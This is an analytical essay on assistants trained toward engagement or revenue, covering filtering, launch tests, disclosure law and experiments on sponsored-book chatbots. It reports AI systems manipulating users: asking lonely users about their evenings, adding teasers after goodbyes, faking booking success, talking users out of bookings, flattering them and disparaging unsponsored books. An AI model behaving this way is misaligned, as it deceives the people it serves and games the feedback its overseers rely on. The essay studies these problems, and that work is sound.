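Delaying the rating also has practical drawbacks. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual responses. A longer wait also gives the assistant more time to influence the person who will give the rating.

A developer could try to penalise that influence directly:

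score = rating − λ × (change in the user's preferences − change expected without the assistant)

Here λ sets how heavily unexpected change counts against the assistant. In 2022, Carroll and others proposed penalizing recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, for changing users' preferences. The last term is the hard part because the developer can only estimate it. Unless someone decides which changes are welcome, the penalty also treats learning to love sushi like coming to believe a conspiracy theory. Williams and colleagues mention the 2022 work among several attempts to deal with the problem, and think it is unclear whether any of them is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

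### Filtering the conversations and limiting the questions

A developer who does train on users' reactions can remove harmful conversations before the model learns from them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini examine each conversation and discard those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale for harm. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

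The filter backfired in the booking setting. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. A traveller will probably discover a false booking at the airport, but may never suspect that a question about the weather was manipulative. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

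The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of it in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

Limits on questions are cruder but easier to check. A company could cap the number of questions per task, or forbid follow-up prompts after the user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment gives some support to a rule about goodbyes, since people who received an ordinary goodbye left after about 16 seconds on average. A cap is harder to set because the right number depends on the task, and an assistant rewarded for every turn will ask as many questions as the cap allows.

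Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks in conversations, easy exits and summaries of how much time people spend. They also show how a company can weaken such a measure. When ChatGPT suggested a break after a long session, the option to keep chatting was a large black button. The option to end the conversation was small text that read "This was helpful", which didn't make its function clear.

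None of these limits controls how a question affects people. The conversations in the booking setting were only two turns long, which was long enough for the model to mislead people.

### Tests that can stop a release

Since training can produce behaviour that nobody planned, a company needs a way to detect it before release and a rule that such findings can delay the launch. OpenAI promised such a rule in May 2025. Ten months later it released GPT-5.3 Instant and had to reduce the model's teasers within two weeks, so either its checks missed them or it didn't consider them serious enough to delay the launch. Monitoring after release can also help. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because its automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content.

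*EUDAIMONIA* could serve as part of a launch test. It contains 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations, and checks each model's replies for problems such as flattery, claims of human experience and engagement hooks. Across 3,147 checks, xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3%, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. These figures show that a company can improve quickly on such measures. They don't show how often the problems occur in ordinary use, because the test includes only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

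A launch rule based on the overall score would miss some changes in specific behaviors. From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5, the rate of failing to make clear that the user was talking to an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points, although the overall score hardly changed. Most of the results are also based on a single reply to an opening message. When the researchers tested 16 models on conversations of up to five turns, failures were more common, and two of the Claude models dropped well down the ranking. The researchers have kept these longer conversations private so that developers can't train on them. They recommend repeating the tests with every release, but a company would still have to decide what score is bad enough to stop a release.

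*EUDAIMONIA* evaluates only what an assistant writes, so a company would also need experiments like Akbulut and colleagues', which measure the effect on people. These extend tests that Google had already reported in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, so a large company can run such studies on its own models. But they are slow and expensive, and an average over thousands of people can hide harm to a few.

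To find that harm, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because general tests may never contain the cue that sets off the behaviour. Usually only the developer has such conversations. The developer could also send the assistant the same request from pairs of invented users who differ in a single trait, such as living alone, and compare the questions each one gets. If only the users who live alone are asked "Have your evenings been a bit quiet lately?", the developer should find out why before releasing the model.

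## What should users be told about the goal, and what does the law require?

A developer can compare the questions its assistant asks lonely people with those it asks everyone else. The woman looking for a restaurant can't, so she depends on what the company tells her. It could tell her six things:

- that she is talking to a machine
- who pays to influence its suggestions
- what goal the company trains it towards, and which measures of use decide whether a new version is released
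- why it is asking a particular question
- that its policy has changed since her last visit, or that she is part of a test
- what the company has measured about its effects on users

A reasonable rule is to tell a user anything that could change what she does next. If she knew that the company earns more from longer conversations, she might ignore a question about her quiet evenings and close the app. She needs to know what each reward signal is for, which a phrase like "trained on hearts" leaves out. She doesn't need to know the signal's exact weight.

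Companies worried about protecting trade secrets, or about restaurants exploiting the details, have a good reason to keep their formulas private. But these worries are a weak reason to withhold one sentence such as "We reward the assistant when diners tell us they enjoyed the meal", which would hardly help a competitor.

### The machine and the money

Lawmakers have done most to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Under Article 50, as given on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a chatbot's provider must design it so that people learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

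This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It gave them no extra time to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only once formally adopted in all the EU's languages.

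Article 50 does not require the provider to explain the assistant's goal. Companies that use AI to read emotions from faces or voices must tell people that the system is operating, but the European Commission notes that they don't have to explain its purpose. Even this rule does not cover an assistant that infers loneliness from a user's typed messages, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data.

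In the United States, New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's companion chatbot law, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. The California law applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs. That would normally exclude a restaurant assistant, but it is less clear whether the law covers one that has learned to ask about quiet evenings.

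The rules on payment are older. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that show consumers search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, considers an advertisement deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it isn't an advertisement. If the bistro pays to be suggested first, the company should disclose this in both the EU and the United States.

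Training can lead an assistant to favor a restaurant that hasn't paid for its position. Suppose every restaurant pays a commission and the bistro's is the highest. An assistant rewarded for revenue will learn to suggest the bistro first, although the bistro's owner never asked for this and may not know about it. The EU rule covers a higher commission paid in return for a better ranking. It is less clear that it covers a preference that emerged in training, or a question like "Would you like to sit outside?", which isn't a search result, even though the woman has the same reason to want to know about these.

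### The goal

The law that comes closest to requiring disclosure of a goal is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Article 27, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms that use recommender systems to set out the main parameters of those systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, and to explain why the system suggests certain information.

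This duty does not apply to most assistants, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation does not do. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". The designation gives OpenAI several new duties, but not those in Article 27. That article does not apply to search engines of any size, as the law firm Freshfields explains in its guide *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*.

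Even if Article 27 did apply, a company could comply without revealing much about the assistant's goal. Parameters are mostly things a system takes into account, such as location or user ratings. "We consider your budget, your location and your earlier bookings" could be a complete and honest list whether the assistant is rewarded for good meals or for long conversations. Article 27 also requires reasons for the relative importance of the parameters, and a demanding regulator could interpret that as covering the goal. EU consumer law has a similar rule for services that let people search among different sellers. That rule probably covers a restaurant assistant's list of suggestions, but it has the same weakness.

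The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell her what it will use the data for. If her answers and ratings will help train the assistant, the company must say so. European privacy regulators have rejected phrases such as "to develop new services" as too vague. "To improve our assistant" seems just as vague if "improve" means keeping people talking for longer.

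But this duty concerns the use of each person's data. Someone who uses the assistant next month will find out what the company does with their answers, but not necessarily which questions the assistant learned to ask from earlier users' answers. The GDPR may also change. In July 2026, a proposal to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

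US consumer law mainly punishes companies for misleading people and rarely requires them to disclose information. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. OpenAI has stated that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, so it could face a deception claim if evidence showed otherwise. Such a claim is harder to make against a company that has never mentioned its goal. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to state their goals, which a general duty to disclose them would remove.

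Regulators can also ask companies directly how their products work. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain to it how their companion-like chatbots work, including how they make money from users' engagement. The orders did not require the companies to share their answers with users.

### Questions, changes and measured effects

None of these rules requires a company to explain an individual question when the assistant asks it. Under the GDPR, the company must tell people whether they are obliged to provide their data and what happens if they don't. It can do this in a privacy notice that the woman sees long before the assistant asks "Are you celebrating something?" If the company uses her answer to estimate how much she'll spend, the notice should cover that purpose.

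The law covers changes to the policy a little better. A 2019 EU directive applies to digital services supplied over a period of time, including many free ones that collect personal data. If a company changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, it must have a valid reason stated in the contract and clearly inform the consumer. A new policy that keeps people talking for longer could well be such a change, though the company might reply that adjusting a model is ordinary maintenance.

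The GDPR also requires a company to tell users before it uses their existing data for a new purpose. For example, a company that collected ratings to find faults must notify users before using those ratings to increase return visits. But a company whose stated purpose was always "improving the service" may argue that rewarding minutes of use instead of enjoyable meals is not a new purpose.

Companies don't have to announce every A/B test either. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). A company that tries a clingier assistant on 1% of its customers must therefore obey the Act's bans, but Article 50 does not require it to tell those customers about the experiment.

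Information about measured effects mostly goes to regulators and researchers. OpenAI has to comply with the DSA's rules for very large search engines by January 2027. It must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental well-being and elections, and undergo independent audits. Approved researchers will be able to request data about these risks. OpenAI must also publish a repository of its advertisements and, according to Freshfields, offer an option for recommendations that aren't based on profiling.

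It is unclear how far these duties apply to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience there. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway. If the Commission agrees, a risk assessment could examine whether follow-up prompts keep vulnerable people talking. Users would still have to look for the published report, and it might only cover effects across millions of people, not their own conversations.

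### Could a question policy be illegal?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus added two more bans to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* confirms that the earlier bans were already in force.

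Four conditions must be met, besides the system being on the market or in use. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It must do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

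In the example where a company rewards its restaurant assistant for longer conversations, the assistant has learned to offer teasers after the booking and to ask lonely users about their evenings.

**Technique.** The questions aren't subliminal in the usual sense, because the user reads every one. The European Commission does list "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, as an example of a subliminal technique. But asking about style before price is very different from flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. The personal question is more likely to count as a purposefully manipulative technique, since such techniques often exploit psychological weaknesses. The teaser could be deceptive if the secret dish is an ordinary one.

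The company is not excused just because nobody planned the question. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission considers that a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it, and it mentions training in which a model games human feedback. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, count only intentional influence as manipulation. The company has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable steps to prevent harm. That defence would be hard to use if the company rewarded long conversations and never checked how the assistant prolonged them.

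The distortion of behaviour has to be substantial. The teaser in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people for about a minute and a half after they said goodbye, which is a small effect. A habit of talking to the assistant every evening for months would be much stronger evidence. Regulators normally consider the average person in the affected group, but the Commission allows them to look at particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. Otherwise, an assistant that asks only lonely people about their evenings might look harmless on average.

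**Impaired decision.** According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. A woman who doesn't know that the company selects questions to keep her talking lacks some of this knowledge. But the prohibition applies only if the system substantially reduces her ability to decide, and she can still see the time and close the app. Disclosing the goal helps a company's defence because the Commission associates lawful persuasion with explaining the system's objectives, although Article 5(1)(a) contains no separate duty to disclose the goal.

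A case against the restaurant assistant would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. Four wasted minutes are not significant harm, and adding them up across a million users doesn't change that. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also insists that the effect on each individual be significant.

The result could be different for a companion app trained in the same way. The Commission gives the example of a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible consequences such as suicide. By contrast, it considers a companion lawful if its human-like features increase engagement but are unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Act's separate ban on exploiting age, disability or social and economic circumstances does not cover loneliness, but exploiting loneliness can still fall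 under Article 5(1)(a).

So a policy trained for time spent is not illegal in itself, and regulators would need evidence of its effects on people. The Commission also favours a narrow reading of the bans in its guidelines, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful against the restaurant company. It doesn't require significant harm, and in its guidance on the directive, the Commission treats continuing to use a service as a decision that an unfair practice can distort. A regulator would still have to show that the questions were misleading or otherwise unfair, not just that they were effective.

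### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits rely largely on state consumer protection laws, which ban deceptive practices much as the federal law does. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the cases as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

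The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that they also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate human compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. The states have yet to prove any of these allegations.

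OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. In its statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company accepted that "no system can be perfect" and called for industry-wide policies. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

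These figures are evidence against the claim that most teenagers can't put the product down. But the average could be 15 minutes even if a small group spent hours, and the most serious allegations concern people in trouble. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a group that monitors children's technology, also doubted whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. It notes that all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections.

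There is little public evidence about the goal itself. The flattering update of April 2025 supports the claim that ChatGPT was too agreeable for a time, but it does not show that OpenAI made it agreeable to increase the time users spent on it. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents about rewards, tests and release decisions. Those documents could settle more than comparing ChatGPT's answers with OpenAI's public promises would.

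### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are normally the clearest sign of what she wants. The February 2025 version already barred the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts.

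Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel a compulsion. The constitution accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason, and suggests that it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them.

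The two documents would lead to similar objections to the personal question, for different reasons. If we start from human intent, the test is whether anything the woman said suggests she wants to talk about her evenings. Under Anthropic's approach, the tests are whether she would be glad of the conversation afterwards and whether the assistant could comfortably tell her why it had asked. Anthropic's approach could allow a friendly question she never requested, but it depends more on the model's judgement of what is good for her.

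Neither document tells her what the company rewards. A statement of intended behaviour describes the assistant a company hopes to produce, but the reward signals used in training can produce one that behaves differently. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec said the model should not be sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released an update that flattered people, and a new reward signal probably played a part. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that the company's training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as described.

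Product metrics can shape an assistant even if every version appears to follow the published principles. Suppose a company trains ten versions each month, reviewers find no manipulation in any of them, and the company releases the one with the most return visits. The assistant may gradually become harder to leave. The principles could stay the same throughout, and the employees who wrote them might not know which metric decided the releases.

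A second company is often involved as well. A restaurant business, for example, can build its assistant on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, write its own instructions and judge the result by its own sales. Anthropic's constitution does not allow such businesses to turn Claude against its users' basic interests, but a diner can't learn from that document whether this business measures bookings, minutes of use or enjoyable meals, so the business has to tell her.

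### A sample disclosure

A restaurant assistant could cover all six items in a short notice, with the first two sentences on the opening screen and the rest one tap away. The company and figures below are invented. A company that rewarded its assistant for long conversations would have to replace the sentence about enjoyable meals with "We train it to keep you talking".

> You are talking to an AI system. Restaurants pay us between 10 cents and $10 when you book, and we show the amount beside each name. We train the assistant to suggest places that diners later tell us they enjoyed. Before releasing a new version, we also look at bookings and return visits. You can skip any question, or tap "Why this question?" to see how your answer will affect the suggestions and whether we use it for anything else. On 1 December we changed the assistant so that it asks about price before style. You are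 also in a test of a version that asks one fewer question. In our last trial, people who used the assistant were slightly more likely than people who saw the full list to choose the restaurants that pay us most. They enjoyed their meals about as much and took two minutes longer to choose.

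## Does disclosure protect users?

A notice like this protects the restaurant assistant's users only if they understand it and can act on it while the assistant is asking them questions. In the closest large experiment, researchers told participants about sponsorship, not about a training goal, and more than half still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the price instead. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about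 20% of the time.

In two preregistered experiments, the researchers compared five groups of about 400 people:

- The first group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top.
- The second talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five.
- The third had a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade them to take sponsored books.
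- The fourth had a chatbot with the same aim, but the researchers warned people beforehand that it would promote some books, and put the label "Sponsored" beside them.
- The fifth had a chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ clearly between models.

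| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
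| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little more influence than a search page. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues had planned the groups to be large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The labelled group also took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two may have differed in other ways. But even if labels cut the share by 15.2 points, 46% of people would still choose a sponsored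 book, twice as many as with the search page.

Hiding the persuasion reduced sales much more than labelling did. A company that cared only about selling sponsored books would do better to push them openly, with labels, than in secret.

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most people who noticed a bias in the persuading chatbots could say which books were favoured, so the low scores mainly reflect people who noticed nothing. In the labelled group, more than 35.1% may have known which books were sponsored, because the survey asked about "bias" and someone could see every label without thinking the chatbot was biased.

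The way the chatbots treated unsponsored books may explain why knowing this helped so little. In the transcripts, the persuading chatbots praised sponsored books and also attached warnings to the others or dismissed them in a flat sentence. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives this way. This is a correlation, since the chatbot chose its own tactics, but it points to a gap in what labels cover. A label on one book gives a reader reason to doubt the praise for that book, but not a warning about another. The labelled chatbot used nearly the same tactics as the unlabelled one, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

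Disclosure would leave a similar gap with questions. If the restaurant assistant marks the bistro as a paying restaurant, the woman knows to be careful about it, but she still doesn't know that the question "Elegant or informal?" removed the trattoria from her list.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the labelled group, 23 of the roughly 155 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and three people switched from the dollar to the book. This group had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something new from the explanation, perhaps how hard the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

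Most people stood by their decision, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. That may be right, but in every group most people had preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so their decisions are weak evidence that the chatbot found them a good match.

The experiment is less like the restaurant assistant than it looks. The persuasion came from written instructions, whereas a trained assistant learns its habits from a reward. Participants didn't spend their own money, and each shopped only once. A notice such as "We train it to keep you talking" also differs from a label because it applies to the whole conversation rather than to something specific on the screen. It could work better or worse than a label.

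### Nudges that survive a warning

Researchers have studied disclosure for longer with nudges, especially defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that such techniques "work best in the dark". If he was right, a company could protect people from a nudge by telling them about it.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether telling people about defaults reduces their influence, using hypothetical instructions for medical care at the end of life. Some people received a form with the answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others received one with the answers favouring prolonging life already ticked. Without a warning, 46.9% of answers about specific treatments favoured comfort on the first form and 30.2% on the second, a difference of about 17 percentage points. When the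 researchers explained the defaults beforehand, the difference fell to about 10 points.

Other participants learned about the defaults only afterwards, and then received a fresh form with nothing ticked. The two groups' answers still differed by 11 points. An early influence can evidently persist after it has been explained and removed, so a notice that users find only after the assistant has asked its questions may not protect them well. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the participants were highly educated, so they may have been unusually good at using a warning.

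Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this advantage disappeared under some corrections for missing or unreliable small studies, and when the researchers looked only at studies with a no-nudge group. Some disclosures asked people outright to help the researchers, which could strengthen a nudge for reasons unrelated to openness. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field studies.

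Participants in these experiments often didn't understand the disclosures. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes several studies in which about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option unprompted, and just under 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. If a warning removed a nudge's effect on everyone who understood it, but only half of people did, the nudge would keep half its effect. Clearer wording might therefore help. In one of the few experiments where disclosure weakened a default, the share of people who gave part of a small bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

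Many nudge researchers welcome the finding that a nudge can still work after people are told about it. In *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021) argue that if people keep following a nudge when they know it is there and how it works, they show that they don't object to the choice. In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the end-of-life experiment, co-author David Hagmann adds the important condition that the default must be the best one for the individual.

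That condition fails in the book experiment, where a computer picked the sponsored books at random, and it would often fail for the bistro too. A person who follows a disclosed nudge may have misunderstood the disclosure or may not know how to correct for the nudge. Her compliance is good evidence of agreement only if she understood what was happening and could easily have done something else.

### Advice that gets worse

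In nudge experiments, the nudge stays the same whether or not people know about it, but with a human adviser, both the adviser and the person being advised can respond to the disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied disclosure with jars of coins. Students saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed how much money was in it. They earned more for more accurate guesses. Each had advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers advised by this second group could read how their adviser was paid in a note in large type under the advice.

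Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, compares the values advisers suggested for jars of money with their own private estimates. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy stayed within a dollar of their private estimates. Those with a hidden conflict of interest exaggerated by $3.32, and those with a disclosed conflict exaggerated by more than $7.

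Disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate more, both because they expect the guesser to discount what they say and because they feel less guilty once the guesser has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms in later studies. To protect themselves, the guessers would have had to know how much to discount the advice, and people generally discount too little.

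Disclosure may not reduce a suggestion's influence at all. In another experiment in the dissertation, students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low. Students' answers shifted towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

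A language model probably doesn't feel guilty, but the employees who set its reward can. A manager who hesitates to reward bookings at the bistro might hesitate less once diners have been notified that restaurants pay. The other mechanism could arise without anyone intending it. If labels make diners distrust paid suggestions, bookings fall, and an assistant rewarded for bookings will learn to ask whatever questions bring bookings back up. The book experiment couldn't have revealed this, because its chatbots followed fixed instructions and did not learn from readers' reactions.

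Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure is weaker when people can refuse in private, so an assistant should be easier to refuse than a doctor. However, some people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept talking to a chatbot out of politeness.

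Cain and Banker think the most serious effect of a disclosure rule may be that it replaces efforts to remove the conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. For the restaurant company, removing the conflict would mean charging every restaurant the same fee or keeping payments out of the reward.

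### Would people exploit a published goal?

Some people object to disclosure because restaurants and users could exploit a goal they know about. How easily they could do so depends on what the company publishes.

Suppose a company says only that it rewards its assistant when diners enjoy their meals. A restaurant can take advantage of that by serving better food. If the company adds that it measures enjoyment with a survey at ten the next morning, a restaurant can offer free desserts to guests who promise a good score. If it also publishes the exact rule by which the assistant drops any restaurant with a main course over $25, restaurants will charge $24.90 and add a fee for bread. Of the goal, the survey and the rule, the goal is the hardest to exploit and the most useful for diners to know. An auditor can examine the survey and the rule in confidence.

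Goals that are poor measures are an exception. If a company announces that it rewards its assistant for bookings, restaurants may arrange fake ones. But the assistant was already learning from a number that has little to do with good meals, so it is better to change the goal.

Users can also exploit what they learn from disclosure. A woman who learns that "Are you celebrating something?" helps the assistant estimate her spending may say no on her birthday. The company loses some information, and she may miss out on a quiet corner table, but it is hard to see why she should have to help the company charge her more.

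Banchio raises a different objection in his article for Bocconi University, where he writes that a fully predictable algorithm is "systematically fragile". But in the model behind this claim, a fixed order of questions puts the company's income at risk, which is no reason to keep a diner uninformed. If the bistro pays the company and the trattoria would suit her better, she benefits when steering fails.

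Fragility could also harm users if the company shared their interests. An assistant that always asks about style first will keep hiding the same cheap restaurant from the same kind of diner. Varying the questions would at least spread the mistakes across different diners and restaurants.

In either case, a fixed order is fragile even when it isn't disclosed, since it fails in the model, where users don't know the order. The company can publish a random policy without giving up its guarantee, which already covers the user whose tastes suit the odds least. It could announce that it opens with the bistro half the time and the grill half the time, and nobody would know which question comes next. Real users who knew the odds might look further ahead than the users in the model and refuse both restaurants, but they would do so because it got them a better dinner.

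So a company can publish its goal without publishing each move. Banchio similarly suggests in his article that asking who designs these conversations, and with what objectives, may matter more than regulating the content they produce.

### What disclosure is for

The experiments with books, forms and coin jars mostly test whether a warning helps people resist influence at the moment they decide. This is the hardest way for a notice to help, because the user has to remember it, connect it to an ordinary question and work out what she would have chosen without the influence. A button that shows all the restaurants would probably help her more than another sentence about the company's goal, because she could use it without doing any of this.

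Choosing between assistants is easier. If one company says it rewards enjoyable meals and another says it rewards long conversations, the woman can pick the first without ever learning to recognise steering. Some indirect evidence suggests that such information would matter to people. Michaelsen reports surveys in which people found open influence more acceptable than hidden influence, and two experiments in which they thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they found out afterwards. But nobody in these studies was asked to choose between two assistants. A comparison also helps only if there is a decent alternative and the companies are telling the truth.

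A user might also read a notice to decide whether to let the company train on her answers. She needs to understand it only once, when she has time to think, and she doesn't have to estimate how a question has affected her. Someone who fails to notice that a book is sponsored may still be able to make that decision.

Auditors and courts can use a disclosure even if no user reads it, because it gives them a promise to check. The book experiment shows how much they might find. One chatbot hid its aim, and nearly all of its users missed it, but the transcripts contained clear signs of it. The chatbot warned people off non-sponsored books 38 percentage points more often than sponsored ones. It also wrote an average of 29 more words about each sponsored book, although it was told to keep the descriptions similar in length. The neutral chatbot's descriptions showed no such difference.

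The researchers could find this pattern because they knew which books were sponsored. An auditor of the restaurant assistant would need similar information about payments. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of a chatbot's instructions and behaviour. For a trained assistant, the auditor would also need to see the reward signals and the measures the company uses to decide which version to release.

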